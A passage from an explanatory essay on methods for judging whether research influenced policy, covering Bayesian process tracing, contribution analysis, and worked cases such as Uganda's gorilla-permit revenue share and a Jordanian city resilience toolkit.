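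Whether pieces of evidence are independent matters most when influence is diffuse. Befani shows how quickly weak evidence can add up. An item with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.6. Six such items, if independent, have a combined likelihood ratio of about 11 (1.5 to the sixth power) and raise confidence to 0.92. Ten raise it above 0.98. She writes that people usually underestimate this effect. But if six advisers all took a concept from the same newspaper column, confidence should stay close to 0.6.

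Fairfield and Charman are more wary of adding up weak evidence. They write that natural scientists would believe noisy data contained a real signal only if they understood the sources of error well, and qualitative researchers may rarely be in that position. An evaluator who relies on many weak items should therefore explain why she thinks they are independent, since her conclusion depends on it.

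### False compared with what?

The second probability in each ratio assumes that the explanation is false, but an explanation can be false in many ways. Fairfield and Charman imagine a murder in which detectives find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other plausible killer is A's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove to frame A, it could easily be there even if A is innocent. If the only other plausible killer is a stranger, the glove is very hard to explain if A is innocent. We therefore can't estimate the probability of finding the glove if A is innocent without specifying who else might have done it.

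They conclude that researchers should write down specific rival explanations before estimating anything, and compare each with the favoured one. Bayes' rule extends to several hypotheses. The evaluator multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Only the relative size of the probabilities affects the answer.

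Their worked case is a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy for the owners of certain shares. The right-wing opposition had blocked the change for years and then voted for it. Fairfield argues that it did so because President Ricardo Lagos publicly challenged it to abolish the subsidy during an election campaign in which inequality had become a major issue, and it would have lost votes by refusing. Two rival explanations are that Chile's stable party institutions encouraged cooperation, and that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005 because fewer eligible shares remained.

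Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before and had always dropped the idea because of resistance from the right. Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony 1,000 times more probable under her explanation than under the institutional one, because the institutions had been the same on the earlier occasions. But they judge it only about twice as probable as under the explanation about wealthy supporters. Lagos and a finance ministry official also told her that Lagos's challenge had forced the right to give way. Since the two men had presumably discussed it, Fairfield and Charman count their remarks as one piece of evidence, ten times more probable under her explanation than under either rival.

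If each explanation starts with a probability of one third, these ratios give the following results:

| Explanation | Prior | After the history of failed attempts | After the two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos's public challenge | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Party institutions | 0.33 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Wealthy supporters had less to lose | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The first piece of evidence all but eliminates the institutional explanation and leaves the probability of the wealthy-supporters explanation unchanged. Someone who had considered only the institutional rival would have gone from 0.5 to 0.999 on that evidence alone. Someone who had combined the two rivals into "Lagos's challenge made no difference" would have needed a likelihood ratio between 2 and 1,000, depending on how plausible each rival was to begin with. If the rivals were equally plausible, the ratio is about 4.

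Fairfield and Charman extend this to four explanations and six pieces of evidence in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), the appendix to their article. They also repeat the analysis for a hostile reader who initially gives Fairfield's explanation a chance of about three in a million. They argue that a reader would need a prior that extreme, or a much lower opinion of the evidence, to stay unconvinced. Two pieces of evidence would not convince the hostile reader, because she starts with odds of 100,000 to 1 against Fairfield's explanation relative to each rival, and the two pieces together favor it over the explanation about wealthy supporters by only about 20 to 1.

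They also want the hypotheses to be mutually exclusive, so that only one can be true. This seems to conflict with Zaks's point that some rivals can be true together. They accept that Lagos's challenge and the shrinking stock of shares might have worked together, so they treat the combination as a separate hypothesis. Befani does not require exclusivity, arguing that several influences on a policy often coexist, and instead compares each claim with its negation. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which holds for any hypothesis, as Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) point out in *Understanding Bayesianism*.

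We can use the imagined draft of Burnham's speech, which copies passages from the AI Security Institute's letter, to calculate what difference a separate hypothesis for the combination makes. We start with a prior of 0.25 for each of four possibilities: the letter alone influenced him, the cyberattack alone did, both did, or neither did. For the probability of finding such a draft, we borrow Befani's figures for matching text, which are 0.5 if the letter had influence and 0.05 if it did not. The draft raises "letter only" and "both" to about 0.45 each and lowers the other two to about 0.05 each. Confidence that the letter mattered therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.91, while confidence that the cyberattack mattered stays at 0.5. If the only hypotheses were "the letter" and "the attack", confidence in the attack would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.09.

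However, the list of hypotheses grows quickly. Adding Burnham's conversation with the company heads would double it to eight, and the evaluator would need a probability for each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. Fairfield and Charman admit that their approach becomes intractable beyond fairly simple causal models. Their appendix on one Chilean reform is longer than the article it came from, which also covered three other cases.

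### Are the numbers more than opinion?

The dispute about Bayes' rule is over the numbers that evaluators put into it, since the rule itself follows from the laws of probability. Fairfield and Charman defend logical Bayesianism, in which a probability is the degree of belief that is rational given certain information, so two people with the same information should arrive at the same number. They contrast this with a "psychological" school that treats probabilities as informed opinion. But they accept that their standard is an ideal, that no clear procedure turns an interview into a probability, and that a number may "simply disguise that ambiguity with false precision".

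Their appendix gives a procedure that makes the guesses more orderly. They first estimate how probable the evidence is under the explanation that fits it best, and these estimates ranged from 3% to 60%. They then judge how much less probable it is under each rival. Because people are poor at judging very small probabilities directly, they express this difference in decibels, the unit used for sound. Ten decibels stand for a ratio of 10, twenty for 100 and thirty for 1,000, so adding decibels is the same as multiplying ratios. They treat about 30 decibels as decisive, so the largest ratio in the Chilean table reflects a judgement that the evidence belongs in the top category rather than a measurement.

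Befani thinks that standard is far too strict. A ratio of about 1,000 turns even odds into a confidence of 0.999, and she sees no reason to ask more of qualitative evidence than of statistics, where 95% is the usual level. From even odds, a ratio of 19, or just under 13 decibels, is enough to reach 0.95. The comparison is loose, because a 95% confidence level in statistics describes how often a procedure gets it right over many uses, not the probability that one hypothesis is true. Her matching text scores 10 decibels, which makes it a smoking gun for her but well short of decisive for Fairfield and Charman. Even her three observations together, treated as independent, come to just under 20 decibels.

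The sharpest criticism came from Zaks. In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2020), she examined four claims that Bayesians make for the method, including that the order of the evidence doesn't matter and that the method guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. She found it useful for research in which theory and evidence develop together, but concluded that in its current state it "introduces more bias than it corrects for". She also questioned whether learning it was worth the time. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, replied with Charman and Fairfield in 2021. They disagreed with her account of the state of the method and were much more positive about what it could do for qualitative research.

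Zaks returned to the subject in *Return to the Scene of the Crime* (2022), where she asked whether the literature equips a reasonable scholar to analyse even the most straightforward case. Her example was a murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand, and three hypotheses: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam did the killing. She worked through the evidence herself, noting her uncertainty at each stage. Fairfield and Charman's book *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* has since provided fuller guidance. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, welcomed it as the first comprehensive approach to formal Bayesian process tracing, though as their co-author he was not a neutral reviewer.

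The Bayesians concede that their method has practical limits. Fairfield and Charman report from teaching it that a day or two of intensive workshops is not enough, and that people's reasoning may get worse before it gets better. They expect little benefit from explicit numbers when the evidence is overwhelming or when all of it is weak. They see more value in using numbers to find where two scholars disagree, such as over a source's honesty or the prior. The two evaluators in the Ghanaian example used their numbers this way, and it didn't matter much that the figures were rough. A stricter trial would have several evaluators estimate the ratios separately from the same documents, then compare the results. Agreement would not prove the estimates right, but wide disagreement would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the same information leads to the same number.

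Other cases can supply some of the numbers. In 2015, the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a model that combines data on many cases with clues from individual ones. It sorts cases by how they would respond to a cause, using terms borrowed from medicine. A government that received some research and then changed its framing could be a "beneficial" case, which changed because of the research, or a "destined" one, which would have changed anyway. Clues from inside the government shift the odds between these two types. Data on other governments help to set the prior. If governments that never saw the research changed just as often, most of those that saw it and changed were probably destined.

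Fairfield and Charman find this model more complicated than necessary for a question about one government. It can express uncertainty about how strong a clue is, but within a single case only the average of the possible values affects the result, so the evaluator still has to estimate probabilities. The model would be hard to apply to AI anyway, since there are few governments to compare and they all read much the same research.

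### Ranges and expert judgement

Evaluators who don't want to commit to a single number can use a range. Befani links verbal descriptions to intervals, so that "high confidence" means 0.85 to 0.95 and "reasonable certainty" means 0.95 to 0.99. The evaluator describes her confidence in words, then calculates the result at each end of the interval. If she has high confidence that matching text would not appear without influence, its probability in that case is 0.05 to 0.15. If matching text has a 0.5 probability of appearing when influence occurred, her posterior is between 0.77 and 0.91. If she is reasonably certain, it is between 0.91 and 0.98. To be cautious, she can report only the verbal category that contains the lowest value.

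Ranges are useful because they show how far a conclusion depends on a guess, but the ends of a range are guesses too. Fairfield and Charman object that a range only moves the arbitrariness somewhere else, and that ranges are hard to carry through the calculation when there are several hypotheses.

An evaluator can also get the probabilities from experts. Befani describes three established procedures for this, which differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other. In the Sheffield method, they discuss their estimates freely and try to agree. The Delphi method allows a limited, controlled exchange. Cooke's method keeps them apart and combines their answers mathematically. The wording of the question also seems to matter. Researchers cautiously agree, with some important exceptions, that people judge more accurately when they think in frequencies. The evaluator might therefore ask the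 experts to imagine 100 similar policy processes in which neither organisation influenced the other, and to say in how many the same amount of matching text would appear, rather than asking for a probability directly.

None of these procedures helps much if everyone involved has overlooked the same rival explanation. Befani expects confirmation bias to make people underestimate both probabilities when they assess an explanation they favour. They underestimate how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were false, because they don't think of other ways it could have arisen. They also underestimate how likely it would be if the explanation were true, which makes failing to find it less damaging. She therefore advises evaluators to distrust low estimates of either probability, especially when the people who commissioned the evaluation have a stake in the answer. A funder of AI safety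 research that claims there was only a 0.05 chance a minister would have spoken of losing control of AI without its work should first have to list the other places he could have come across the idea.

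## How does contribution analysis work?

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, proposed contribution analysis in 1999 to address a practical problem in government reporting. A department that trains teachers or discourages smoking usually collects figures on the results, but an improvement in those figures does not show whether the department had anything to do with it. At first Mayne only wanted managers to build what he called a performance story from the monitoring data they already had, with a little new data where necessary.

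Mayne's claims for contribution analysis grew considerably, as *Contribution Analysis Applied* (Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire, 2011) showed. In 1999 and 2001 he accepted that an experiment was the best way to find out whether a programme had caused a result, and claimed only that his method could establish a "plausible association" between programme and result. By 2011 he was arguing that experiments are often impossible or impractical for complex programmes, and that an evaluator without one can still infer, with reasonable confidence, that a programme helped to cause a result. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) adds that Mayne, a practitioner, developed the method before he worked out most of the theory of causation behind it. It also cites a suggestion by the evaluator James McDavid that some evaluations are contribution analyses only in name. Readers should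 therefore check whether an evaluation claims only a plausible association or claims that the programme helped to cause the result.

### The six steps

In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne describe the later version and apply it to an invented programme that trains teachers to give girls more support. Two years after the training began, girls' test scores have risen, and an evaluator has to say whether the training contributed.

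1. She settles the question. This means deciding which cause and which effect she is asking about, how confident the answer needs to be, and what else might have raised the scores. She also checks whether the programme was big enough to have made a difference.
2. She writes the theory of change. Trained teachers become more supportive, girls become keener on school, and their results improve. Each link has assumptions, such as girls having time to absorb the new lessons, and risks, such as only teachers who already cared about girls' education coming to the training.
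3. She collects the evidence that already exists. Earlier research shows that good teaching improves results, but there is little on whether making teachers more aware of girls' difficulties does.
4. She writes a first contribution story, which says how likely it is that the training worked and how, and marks the links that look weak.
5. She gathers new evidence, mainly on the weak links and on other influences.
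6. She revises the story and judges how strong it now is. If the evidence is still weak, she goes back to step five.

The first four steps mostly take place before any fieldwork, and during them an evaluator of research influence has to specify what changed. *Contribution of the Alive & Thrive–UNICEF advocacy efforts*, on infant-feeding policy in Southeast Asia, starts from the question of whether the advocacy contributed to policy changes in each country. The evaluators then divided this into smaller questions about what the advocates did, what else influenced the process, which policies changed and how progress came about. Someone evaluating conceptual safety work would need a similar list, with changes in framing instead of policy.

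In *Beyond Indicators and Success Stories*, which adapts contribution analysis for research programmes, a contribution claim covers a single link, such as a workshop that led to a particular intermediate result. A contribution story joins several of these claims into an account of the whole change, using several people's recollections and supporting documents.

Befani and Mayne's example also shows how the story can change. The evaluator discovers that a nearby garment factory closed during the programme, which gave girls who had worked there in the afternoons more time to study. The training had led teachers to add a module on what education could do for girls' futures. In the revised story, the training helped because the closure gave the girls the time they needed to absorb this module. The same training might therefore achieve much less in a town where the factory is still open.

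### A needed part of a package

Mayne's later claim depends on a particular idea of what a cause is. Suppose a faulty wire sparks next to a pile of newspapers in an empty house, and the house burns down. The spark would not have been enough without the newspapers, or if someone had been there to put out the fire. But the newspapers would not have caught fire without the spark, so it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to burn the house down. Other sets of conditions, such as a dropped cigarette and a dry carpet, could also have burned it down.

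The philosopher John Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an Insufficient but Necessary part of a package that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient. Mayne adopted the idea in 2012 and called a programme of this kind a contributory cause. In the invented school, the training and the free time belong to one package, but other packages, such as smaller classes and free textbooks, might also have raised the scores.

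The idea of a contributory cause helps when an outcome is overdetermined. Burnham might have given a similar speech without the AI Security Institute's letter, but the letter can still be a contributory cause of the speech he gave if it was a necessary part of the combination of factors that produced it.

However, the word "needed" brings back part of the problem Mayne hoped to avoid. We can say the spark was needed only because we believe the newspapers would not have burned without it, and that is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. It is a smaller claim than one about everything that could have led to a fire, and we know enough about newspapers to make it safely. A similar claim about a prime minister is less safe because we know much less about how prime ministers would have acted otherwise.

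The definition is also broad. The oxygen in the house was needed too, and so were the telephone lines that Burnham and the company heads used. Even a correct finding that research was one needed part among many may not be very interesting, so the evaluator still has to explain why this part deserves attention, perhaps because it was unusual or because a funder could supply more of it.

### When is a claim credible?

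Befani and Mayne give four conditions for inferring that a programme contributed. The last column of the table applies them to an imagined claim that a think tank's paper changed how a minister describes AI risk.

| Condition | What the evaluator has to show | How the claim about the paper could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible theory of change | The chain of steps is reasoned, fits earlier research and has the support of key people involved | Nobody can say who would have passed the paper to the minister |
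| Activities carried out | The programme did what the theory describes | The think tank published the paper but cancelled its briefing for officials |
| Chain confirmed by evidence | The expected results occurred and the assumptions held | Officials came to the briefing, but their later documents describe the threat exactly as before |
| Other influences accounted for | Other factors made no significant difference, or the theory now includes them | The minister's language changed after a visit to an AI company, which the evaluator never looked into |

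The third condition is weaker than it sounds, because every result in a chain can occur without one having led to the next. Teachers might attend the training, but their teaching might then improve because a new head teacher arrived. An evaluator who checks only whether each result occurred would count this as a confirmed theory of change. She also needs evidence that each result led to the next, such as teachers using techniques that only the training covered.

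Mayne also relaxed his treatment of other influences. Dybdal and colleagues report that his 2011 criteria included disproving alternative explanations. In the version he wrote with Befani, the evaluator may instead add another influence to the package. That makes sense when causes work together, as the training and the factory closure did. But it also lets her relabel any rival explanation she fails to disprove as a supporting factor. She should add an influence only if she has evidence that it worked together with the others in the package. In the school example, that evidence might be girls' accounts of what they did with their free afternoons.

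### Tobacco research in Canada

Mayne designed the method for programmes with activities and outputs, but research influences policy less directly. Riley, Kernoghan and colleagues (2018), in *Using contribution analysis to evaluate the impacts of research on policy*, applied it to three changes in tobacco policy: smoke-free blocks of flats, smoke-free outdoor spaces and the regulation of flavoured tobacco. The Propel Centre for Population Health Impact, at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, had produced the research and was evaluating its own influence. According to Research to Action's *Learn to use contribution analysis for evaluation of policy research impact* (2023), the evaluators had to reconstruct theories of change for events that had already happened.

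Riley and colleagues used nested theories of change, which Mayne recommended for complicated programmes. One simple chain describes the whole process, and a more detailed one describes what must happen within a particular group of people. They also drew on social science theories, to avoid relying only on their own ideas of how research persuades people. They tested the chains against quantitative and qualitative data from a range of sources, using several complementary methods of analysis.

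Waterloo Regional Housing, a local landlord, gives an idea of what a nested theory could contain. In 2011 the University of Waterloo (2011) announced that the landlord had banned smoking under all new leases, with Propel's help. This is the university's own publicity and not a finding of the study, but we can sketch a theory of change from it. The overall chain runs from research to the landlord's decision to the new leases. For the nested part, we could use a model Mayne favoured, in which people act when they have the capability, opportunity and motivation. The landlord's managers would have to know how to write and enforce such a lease, believe that the law allowed it, and want to do it. Complaints from tenants could supply the motivation. Ryan Kennedy, a Propel scientist, addressed the legal point when he said that in Canada "there is no legal right to smoke", as quoted in the University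 of Waterloo's *Is your neighbour's smoking addiction killing you?*

Kennedy evaluated the no-smoking project and made a video encouraging other communities to copy it. His evaluation could have influenced other landlords, but it can't have caused the policy it was evaluating. To credit Propel with Waterloo's decision, we would need to know what its researchers did beforehand. We would also have to consider the role of the region's public health department, which helped the landlord develop the policy.

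Riley and colleagues called a method "good enough" only if it was relevant to the aims of contribution analysis, rigorous enough to support credible claims, and feasible. Feasibility is a serious constraint. Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, two experienced practitioners, warned in 2012 that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions in one evaluation. The rigour needed depends on the decision that follows, so Mayne's first step includes setting the level of confidence required. A centre that wants to improve its own work can probably accept more doubt than a funder choosing between large grants.

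The study's main goal was to experiment with methods, so it is better evidence that a research centre can carry out a contribution analysis than that Propel's research changed tobacco policy.

### Does the evaluator confirm the story she began with?

An evaluator who writes a story and then looks for evidence to strengthen it will probably end up believing it. The steps encourage this because step six has her gather more evidence if the evidence is weak, but they don't require her to keep looking if it is strong. She can also revise the story whenever a finding doesn't fit, so the final version will almost certainly match the evidence she collected. The initial story may be biased too. Dybdal and colleagues note that evaluators often base their theories of change largely on the assumptions of the people running the programme.

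Part of the remedy is to ask more people at the start. In *How can a research program influence public policy*, the theory of change comes from a survey, interviews and workshops, which makes it harder for one group's account to dominate. Befani and Mayne would ask pupils, parents and school administrators to name any changes in the past two years that might have helped, and to explain why. They would give more weight to answers crediting the teaching if the interviewer had made people less likely to mention it. Someone interviewing British officials about AI could likewise avoid mentioning research when asking what had changed their minds.

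In 2012, Sebastian Lemire and colleagues proposed a more formal check called the Relevant Explanation Finder. It is a table in which the evaluator lists influencing factors and alternative explanations alongside the assumptions of her theory. For each factor or explanation, she records its type, the level at which it operates and how much influence it had, rated on criteria such as certainty and robustness. In *Community health workers' involvement in mother–child care*, researchers in Burkina Faso found that more women were attending consultations after childbirth, then used the table to identify what besides the project they were evaluating might have helped or hindered attendance.

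For Burnham's speech, ControlAI's briefings would have a row in the table, and the evaluator would have to record that the group briefed the Prime Minister's office before Burnham held the post. The table makes it harder to ignore a rival explanation, and a sceptical reader can see how the evaluator treated each one. Nielsen and Lemire report that one team found the table useful in evaluating a public health programme in primary schools but wanted simpler criteria. The evaluator can enter only the rivals she has heard of, so she could ask someone who doubts the claim to add rows before she collects any evidence.

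Contribution analysis requires an evaluator to verify the causal links but gives little guidance on which evidence would verify them, so Befani and Mayne use the tests of process tracing in steps five and six. The evaluator first applies hoop tests to every candidate cause and eliminates any that fail. If the training raised the scores, a considerable number of teachers must have taken it, and the girls' opinions of their teachers should be at least neutral. If the factory closure raised them, the factory must have employed many girls, and they must have gained free time instead of taking other work.

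She then looks for smoking guns for each surviving cause separately, since evidence for the training may not count against the closure. Befani and Mayne suggest describing each mechanism in enough detail that the whole sequence would be unlikely to occur without it. As an invented example, suppose each of five steps has a probability of 0.9 if the training worked and 0.5 if it did not. Observing one step gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.64. If the steps are independent, observing all five gives a ratio of about 19, which raises the same prior to 0.95.

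That condition is hard to meet. If a new head teacher improved the teaching, the girls' interest and their scores would probably follow, whether or not the training had any effect. Suppose the first step still has a probability of 0.5 when the training did nothing, but each later step has a probability of 0.9 once the first has happened. The ratio for all five steps then falls back to 1.8. Research on AI has a similar problem. After an alarming incident, officials may look up the literature on loss of control, cite it in a briefing and pass the concept to their minister. Most of the later steps would look the same as if the research had come first. An evaluator should therefore look hardest for evidence about what started the chain.

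Befani and Mayne end by testing the complete theory of change against every alternative. They treat this test as doubly decisive because no plausible rival should be left by then. They accept that evaluators often won't get that far. Those evaluators can be more or less confident that particular factors contributed, but can't conclude that their theory is the best explanation. Befani and Mayne's example is hypothetical, so it shows how the two methods fit together but not whether combining them gives better answers.

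### How much did it contribute?

Someone who pays for a programme usually wants to know how much difference it made. Mayne often advised rephrasing that question, but he recognised that clients would go on asking it. His three levels of contribution claim, from 2011, describe how far along the causal chain the evidence reaches. At the lowest level, the programme has a theory of change and has delivered its outputs. At the next, the evaluator has also observed immediate results and has evidence that the programme was instrumental in them. At the highest, she has evidence on later outcomes and the main assumptions behind them. The levels do not measure the size of the effect, so a programme could have strong evidence all the way along the chain and still have made only a small difference.

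Befani and Mayne state that their procedure assesses confidence that there was an impact and does not measure the impact itself. If an evaluator reports 95% confidence that research contributed to a speech, a funder still does not know whether it contributed a lot.

The credit for a result may not be divisible among the causes in a package. If the girls' scores would have risen only with both the training and the free time, removing either one removes the whole gain. By that measure, each deserves 100% of the credit, which makes 200% in total. Befani and Mayne call dividing the credit inside a package "a futile exercise". But if an awareness campaign raised some girls' scores independently of the package, an evaluator could in principle estimate its effect and add it to the package's.

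Giel Ton, an evaluator who worked with Mayne on this problem, has explored contribution scores, which rank the causes in a case by their relative importance. Nielsen and Lemire report that evaluators can sometimes estimate the size of a contribution numerically. A funder can learn from a ranking that officials thought an incident mattered more than a paper. But unless the scores rest on some estimate of what would have happened otherwise, they are judgements about importance rather than measured effects.

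Evaluators often avoid numbers by writing that research "sped up" or "shaped" a decision, but both phrases still imply something about the size of the contribution. "Sped up" means that the decision would have come anyway, but later. Suppose a government passes a law on AI testing in 2027 that it would otherwise have passed in 2029. The funder can then count only the benefits of having the law two years earlier. If an incident in 2028 would have prompted the same law, the contribution shrinks to one year. A planned timetable or an existing draft bill can help evaluators estimate when the law would otherwise have passed, but that date usually remains a guess.

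"Shaped" means that the content of the decision would otherwise have been different. The evaluator has to say which feature changed and what would have taken its place. The institute's letter may have affected the threat Burnham named, while his proposal for an international agreement came from somewhere else. An earlier draft of the speech that dealt only with cyberattacks would support that. A draft that already described AI improving itself would suggest that the letter supplied some wording and perhaps some authority. The claim that the letter "shaped" the speech is consistent with either draft, so it is too vague without these details.

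A good contribution analysis can still help a funder decide what to do next. She can conclude that the research probably played a part, and identify which people it worked through and what else had to be in place. If papers on loss of control reached ministers only in departments with a technically trained adviser, she might fund advisers as well as papers, or expect little from papers in departments without one.

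A funder can't use contribution analysis to assign the research a particular share of the credit, divide a policy's benefits by the cost of a grant, or rank two grants by influence because the evidence for one is stronger. If she thinks a paper brought a policy forward by one to twelve months, her highest estimate of its value is twelve times her lowest, and better evidence that the paper contributed will not narrow that range. She also has to ask whether the researchers would have written the paper without her money. If another funder would have paid for it, her grant may have added almost nothing, even though the paper contributed to the policy.

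## How have these methods fared on real research?

According to Befani, evaluators had used Bayesian process tracing in only a few real evaluations by 2021. One examined whether research had influenced officials in Uganda. It is unusually useful because the evaluators gave numerical confidence levels for individual steps, so others can check the arithmetic.

### A larger share of the gorilla money

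People who live near Bwindi Impenetrable National Park, in southwest Uganda, receive part of the money tourists pay for permits to see its mountain gorillas. In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority raised the communities' share from $5 to $10 per permit. The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network led by the London-based research institute IIED, had asked for this increase.

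The request came out of research by the network and two partners into why people around Bwindi kept using the park's resources illegally, despite many years of projects that tried to combine conservation with development. The study found that people felt the benefits of conservation were unfairly shared, and that this was a major reason. The network's chairman then wrote to the authority asking it to raise the share from $5 to $10. A member of the authority who also belonged to the network championed the change there.

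An IIED team evaluating the network's role first claimed that the network had triggered the decision, but that claim did not last. Barbara Befani, who advised the team on method, said in the IIED interview *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017) that they learned very early that the network had not produced the change on its own. Communities were pressing especially hard because the gorilla fee had just gone up, and the authority had become worried about the link between illegal activity and discontent over the money. If that pressure was building before the chairman wrote his letter, the network probably didn't start the process, though it may have affected how fast the authority moved and what it decided.

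The team therefore replaced its claim with two smaller ones. It put its confidence at 0.75 that the network had "accelerated" the decision and at 0.73 that the network had "shaped" it. The summary of the full evaluation, IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, uses the same two verbs but says only that the network "appeared" to have done these things. It also describes the change as a rise in the permit fee, although only the communities' share of the fee rose, from $5 to $10.

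If the evaluators started at even odds, a confidence of 0.75 means that their combined evidence had a likelihood ratio of 3. In the Ghanaian example, the more sceptical evaluator gave the same ratio to a single remark that might have been politeness. Both verbs also depend on what the board would have done without the letter, and when. For example, it might have settled on $7.

### How likely is the whole chain?

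The network's claim had several steps, and the team held that the whole claim deserved as much confidence as its weakest step. The step in which the research motivated the decision came out at 0.69, and another step was also below 0.73. By the team's own rule, a claim that includes both steps deserves at most 0.69, not 0.73.

The rule also gives too high a figure, because the doubts about separate steps compound. The whole chain is as likely as its weakest step only if the other steps are certain to hold whenever that one does. If the steps were independent, the figure for the Ugandan chain would be about 0.49, with most of the reduction coming from the two weakest steps (0.69 × 0.73 is about 0.50). The steps are probably linked, because a board that took the research seriously was also more likely to take notice of a letter based on it. A reasonable figure is therefore between 0.49 and 0.69.

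One defence of 0.73 is that the network may have shaped the decision through its letter and its ally inside the authority, whether or not the research moved anyone on the board. The research step would then not be part of the chain, and its 0.69 would not limit the 0.73. But this defence credits the network's lobbying, whereas a funder of research wants to know whether the research had an effect. The research might have been no more than a respectable reason for a request the network would have made anyway.

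Befani later stated the rule as a limit, writing that confidence in a whole explanation should not exceed the lowest confidence in any of its parts. She cites the Ugandan work for this in a section on an evaluation of a British electricity market scheme. In a study of deforestation in Brazil, she and Frederico Brandao went further and multiplied their confidence in the separate parts. They were 0.97 confident that a series of enforcement raids had reduced forest clearing, 0.92 confident that credit restrictions had, and 0.97 confident that agreements with slaughterhouses had. Their confidence that all three had worked was 0.86, compared with 0.92 under the weakest-step rule, and their confidence that at least one had worked was 0.9999.

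Those two answers differ a lot although they rest on the same evidence, so a reader needs to know which question an evaluator answered. Both figures also depend on the three verdicts being independent, which is doubtful because the study tested the raids and the credit restrictions partly against the same yearly deforestation data.

### From 0.73 to 0.99

In 2021 Befani used the Ugandan case again to teach her method and reached a much higher figure. She claimed that the network had contributed to the decision by influencing its content and perhaps its timing. The table gives her estimates for the four observations that bear on this claim, with the ratios calculated from those estimates.

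| Evidence | Probability if the network contributed | Probability if it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails or minutes in which people discuss the network's findings | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| The letter asking for $10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| No other research report with similar conclusions | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Board minutes in which a network member proposes the change and cites the research | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |

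Multiplying these likelihood ratios gives 165, which raises even odds to a confidence of 0.994. The board minutes contribute the most to this result. The calculation assumes the evaluators had them, but it is not clear that they did. In the IIED interview, Befani said that confidence in some parts of the claim was not very high because the team could not talk to people who might have given it stronger evidence.

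Without the minutes, the remaining ratios multiply to about 14 and confidence falls to 0.93. If the evaluators had read the minutes and found no such proposal, that item's ratio would have been 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and confidence would have been 0.85. The 0.994 is better read as the confidence the team could have reached with good access than as a correction to its original figures.

The low probabilities in the third column are also open to question, because they assume that the network would rarely have asked for exactly what the board later approved unless it had influenced the board. But the network had a member inside the authority, who may have known that the board was ready to go to $10 and told the chairman to ask for it. The influence would then have run from the officials to the network. If we raise the probability of such a letter without influence from 0.15 to 0.40, and leave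 out the minutes, confidence is 0.84. Dated drafts of the letter, and the authority's papers from the months before it, would help to show which way the influence ran.

Befani lists written evidence that the board was already considering a similar change but hadn't settled the details or realised how urgent it was. She treats such a document as strong evidence for that claim and as neutral on whether the network contributed. This makes sense for the claims that the network "accelerated" or "shaped" the change, since both could be true if the board was already considering it. But the same document would nearly rule out the claim that the network "triggered" the change. The smaller claims survived partly because much less evidence could count against them.

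### Linked evidence and a possible rival

The letter and the minutes also test a narrower claim, that the network used its findings to ask for the rise. Befani accepts that the two documents are not fully independent, because a group that had written such a letter would probably repeat its request at the meeting. She suggests discounting the minutes by moving each of their two probabilities a quarter of the way towards the other. For this claim, the probabilities change from 0.60 and 0.01 to 0.45 and 0.16. Confidence in the claim then falls from 0.9997 to 0.993, and a second round of discounting lowers it to 0.988.

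The discount makes little difference here because the letter alone gives a confidence of 0.98. It matters much more when the evidence is weak. In another of her examples, two ambiguous items give a confidence of 0.69 if they are independent, 0.55 after one discount and 0.49 after two. The size of the discount, a quarter, is a convention, and an evaluator can't determine from the evidence whether to apply it once or twice. In cases like the second example, the number of times it is applied determines whether the verdict leans towards the claim.

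The third row of the table treats the fact that nobody found another report with similar conclusions as evidence for the network's influence. An evaluator would need to examine at least one document, ACODE's *Sustainable Conservation of Bwindi Impenetrable National Park and Community Welfare Improvement*. This policy brief from a Ugandan research organisation recommends raising the communities' share from $5 to $10. It seems to date from February 2015, four months after the board's decision, so its publication can't have prompted the decision. ACODE may also have drawn on the network's research, in which case the brief would not be a rival explanation for the decision.

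An earlier draft could still have reached the board. By Befani's estimates, finding a separate report would raise the chance that the authority had relied on someone else's research from about 1% to about 9%. The chance stays low mainly because she gives much more weight to the minutes and emails that mention the network's findings. Without those, an evaluator would have little evidence of which report the authority had relied on.

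### A toolkit that arrived too late

The same problem with dates came up in Jordan, where the evaluation favoured the research. IIED wanted to know whether its toolkit for studying cities in crisis, which included interview templates, had influenced the municipality of Greater Amman. After a few interviews, the evaluators narrowed the claim to the city's resilience strategy. They then found that IIED had published the toolkit a month after the strategy came out.

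Taken at face value, that is a failed hoop test. The evaluators asked more questions and learned that people had been using the toolkit in draft. In the final version of the claim, Befani reports, the draft influenced the interview questions for a study by the aid organisation IRC, the study led to a short paper of recommendations, and the municipality used those recommendations in its strategy.

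Rescuing a claim after it fails a test is often a bad sign, but it is acceptable here because the new claim led to fresh predictions that could easily have been wrong. Simply replying that drafts often circulate early would have added no evidence. If IRC had used the draft, its interview questions should resemble the templates, and 11 of the 15 sets of questions contained extensive text that appeared to come from them. Befani's confidence in this step is above 0.99.

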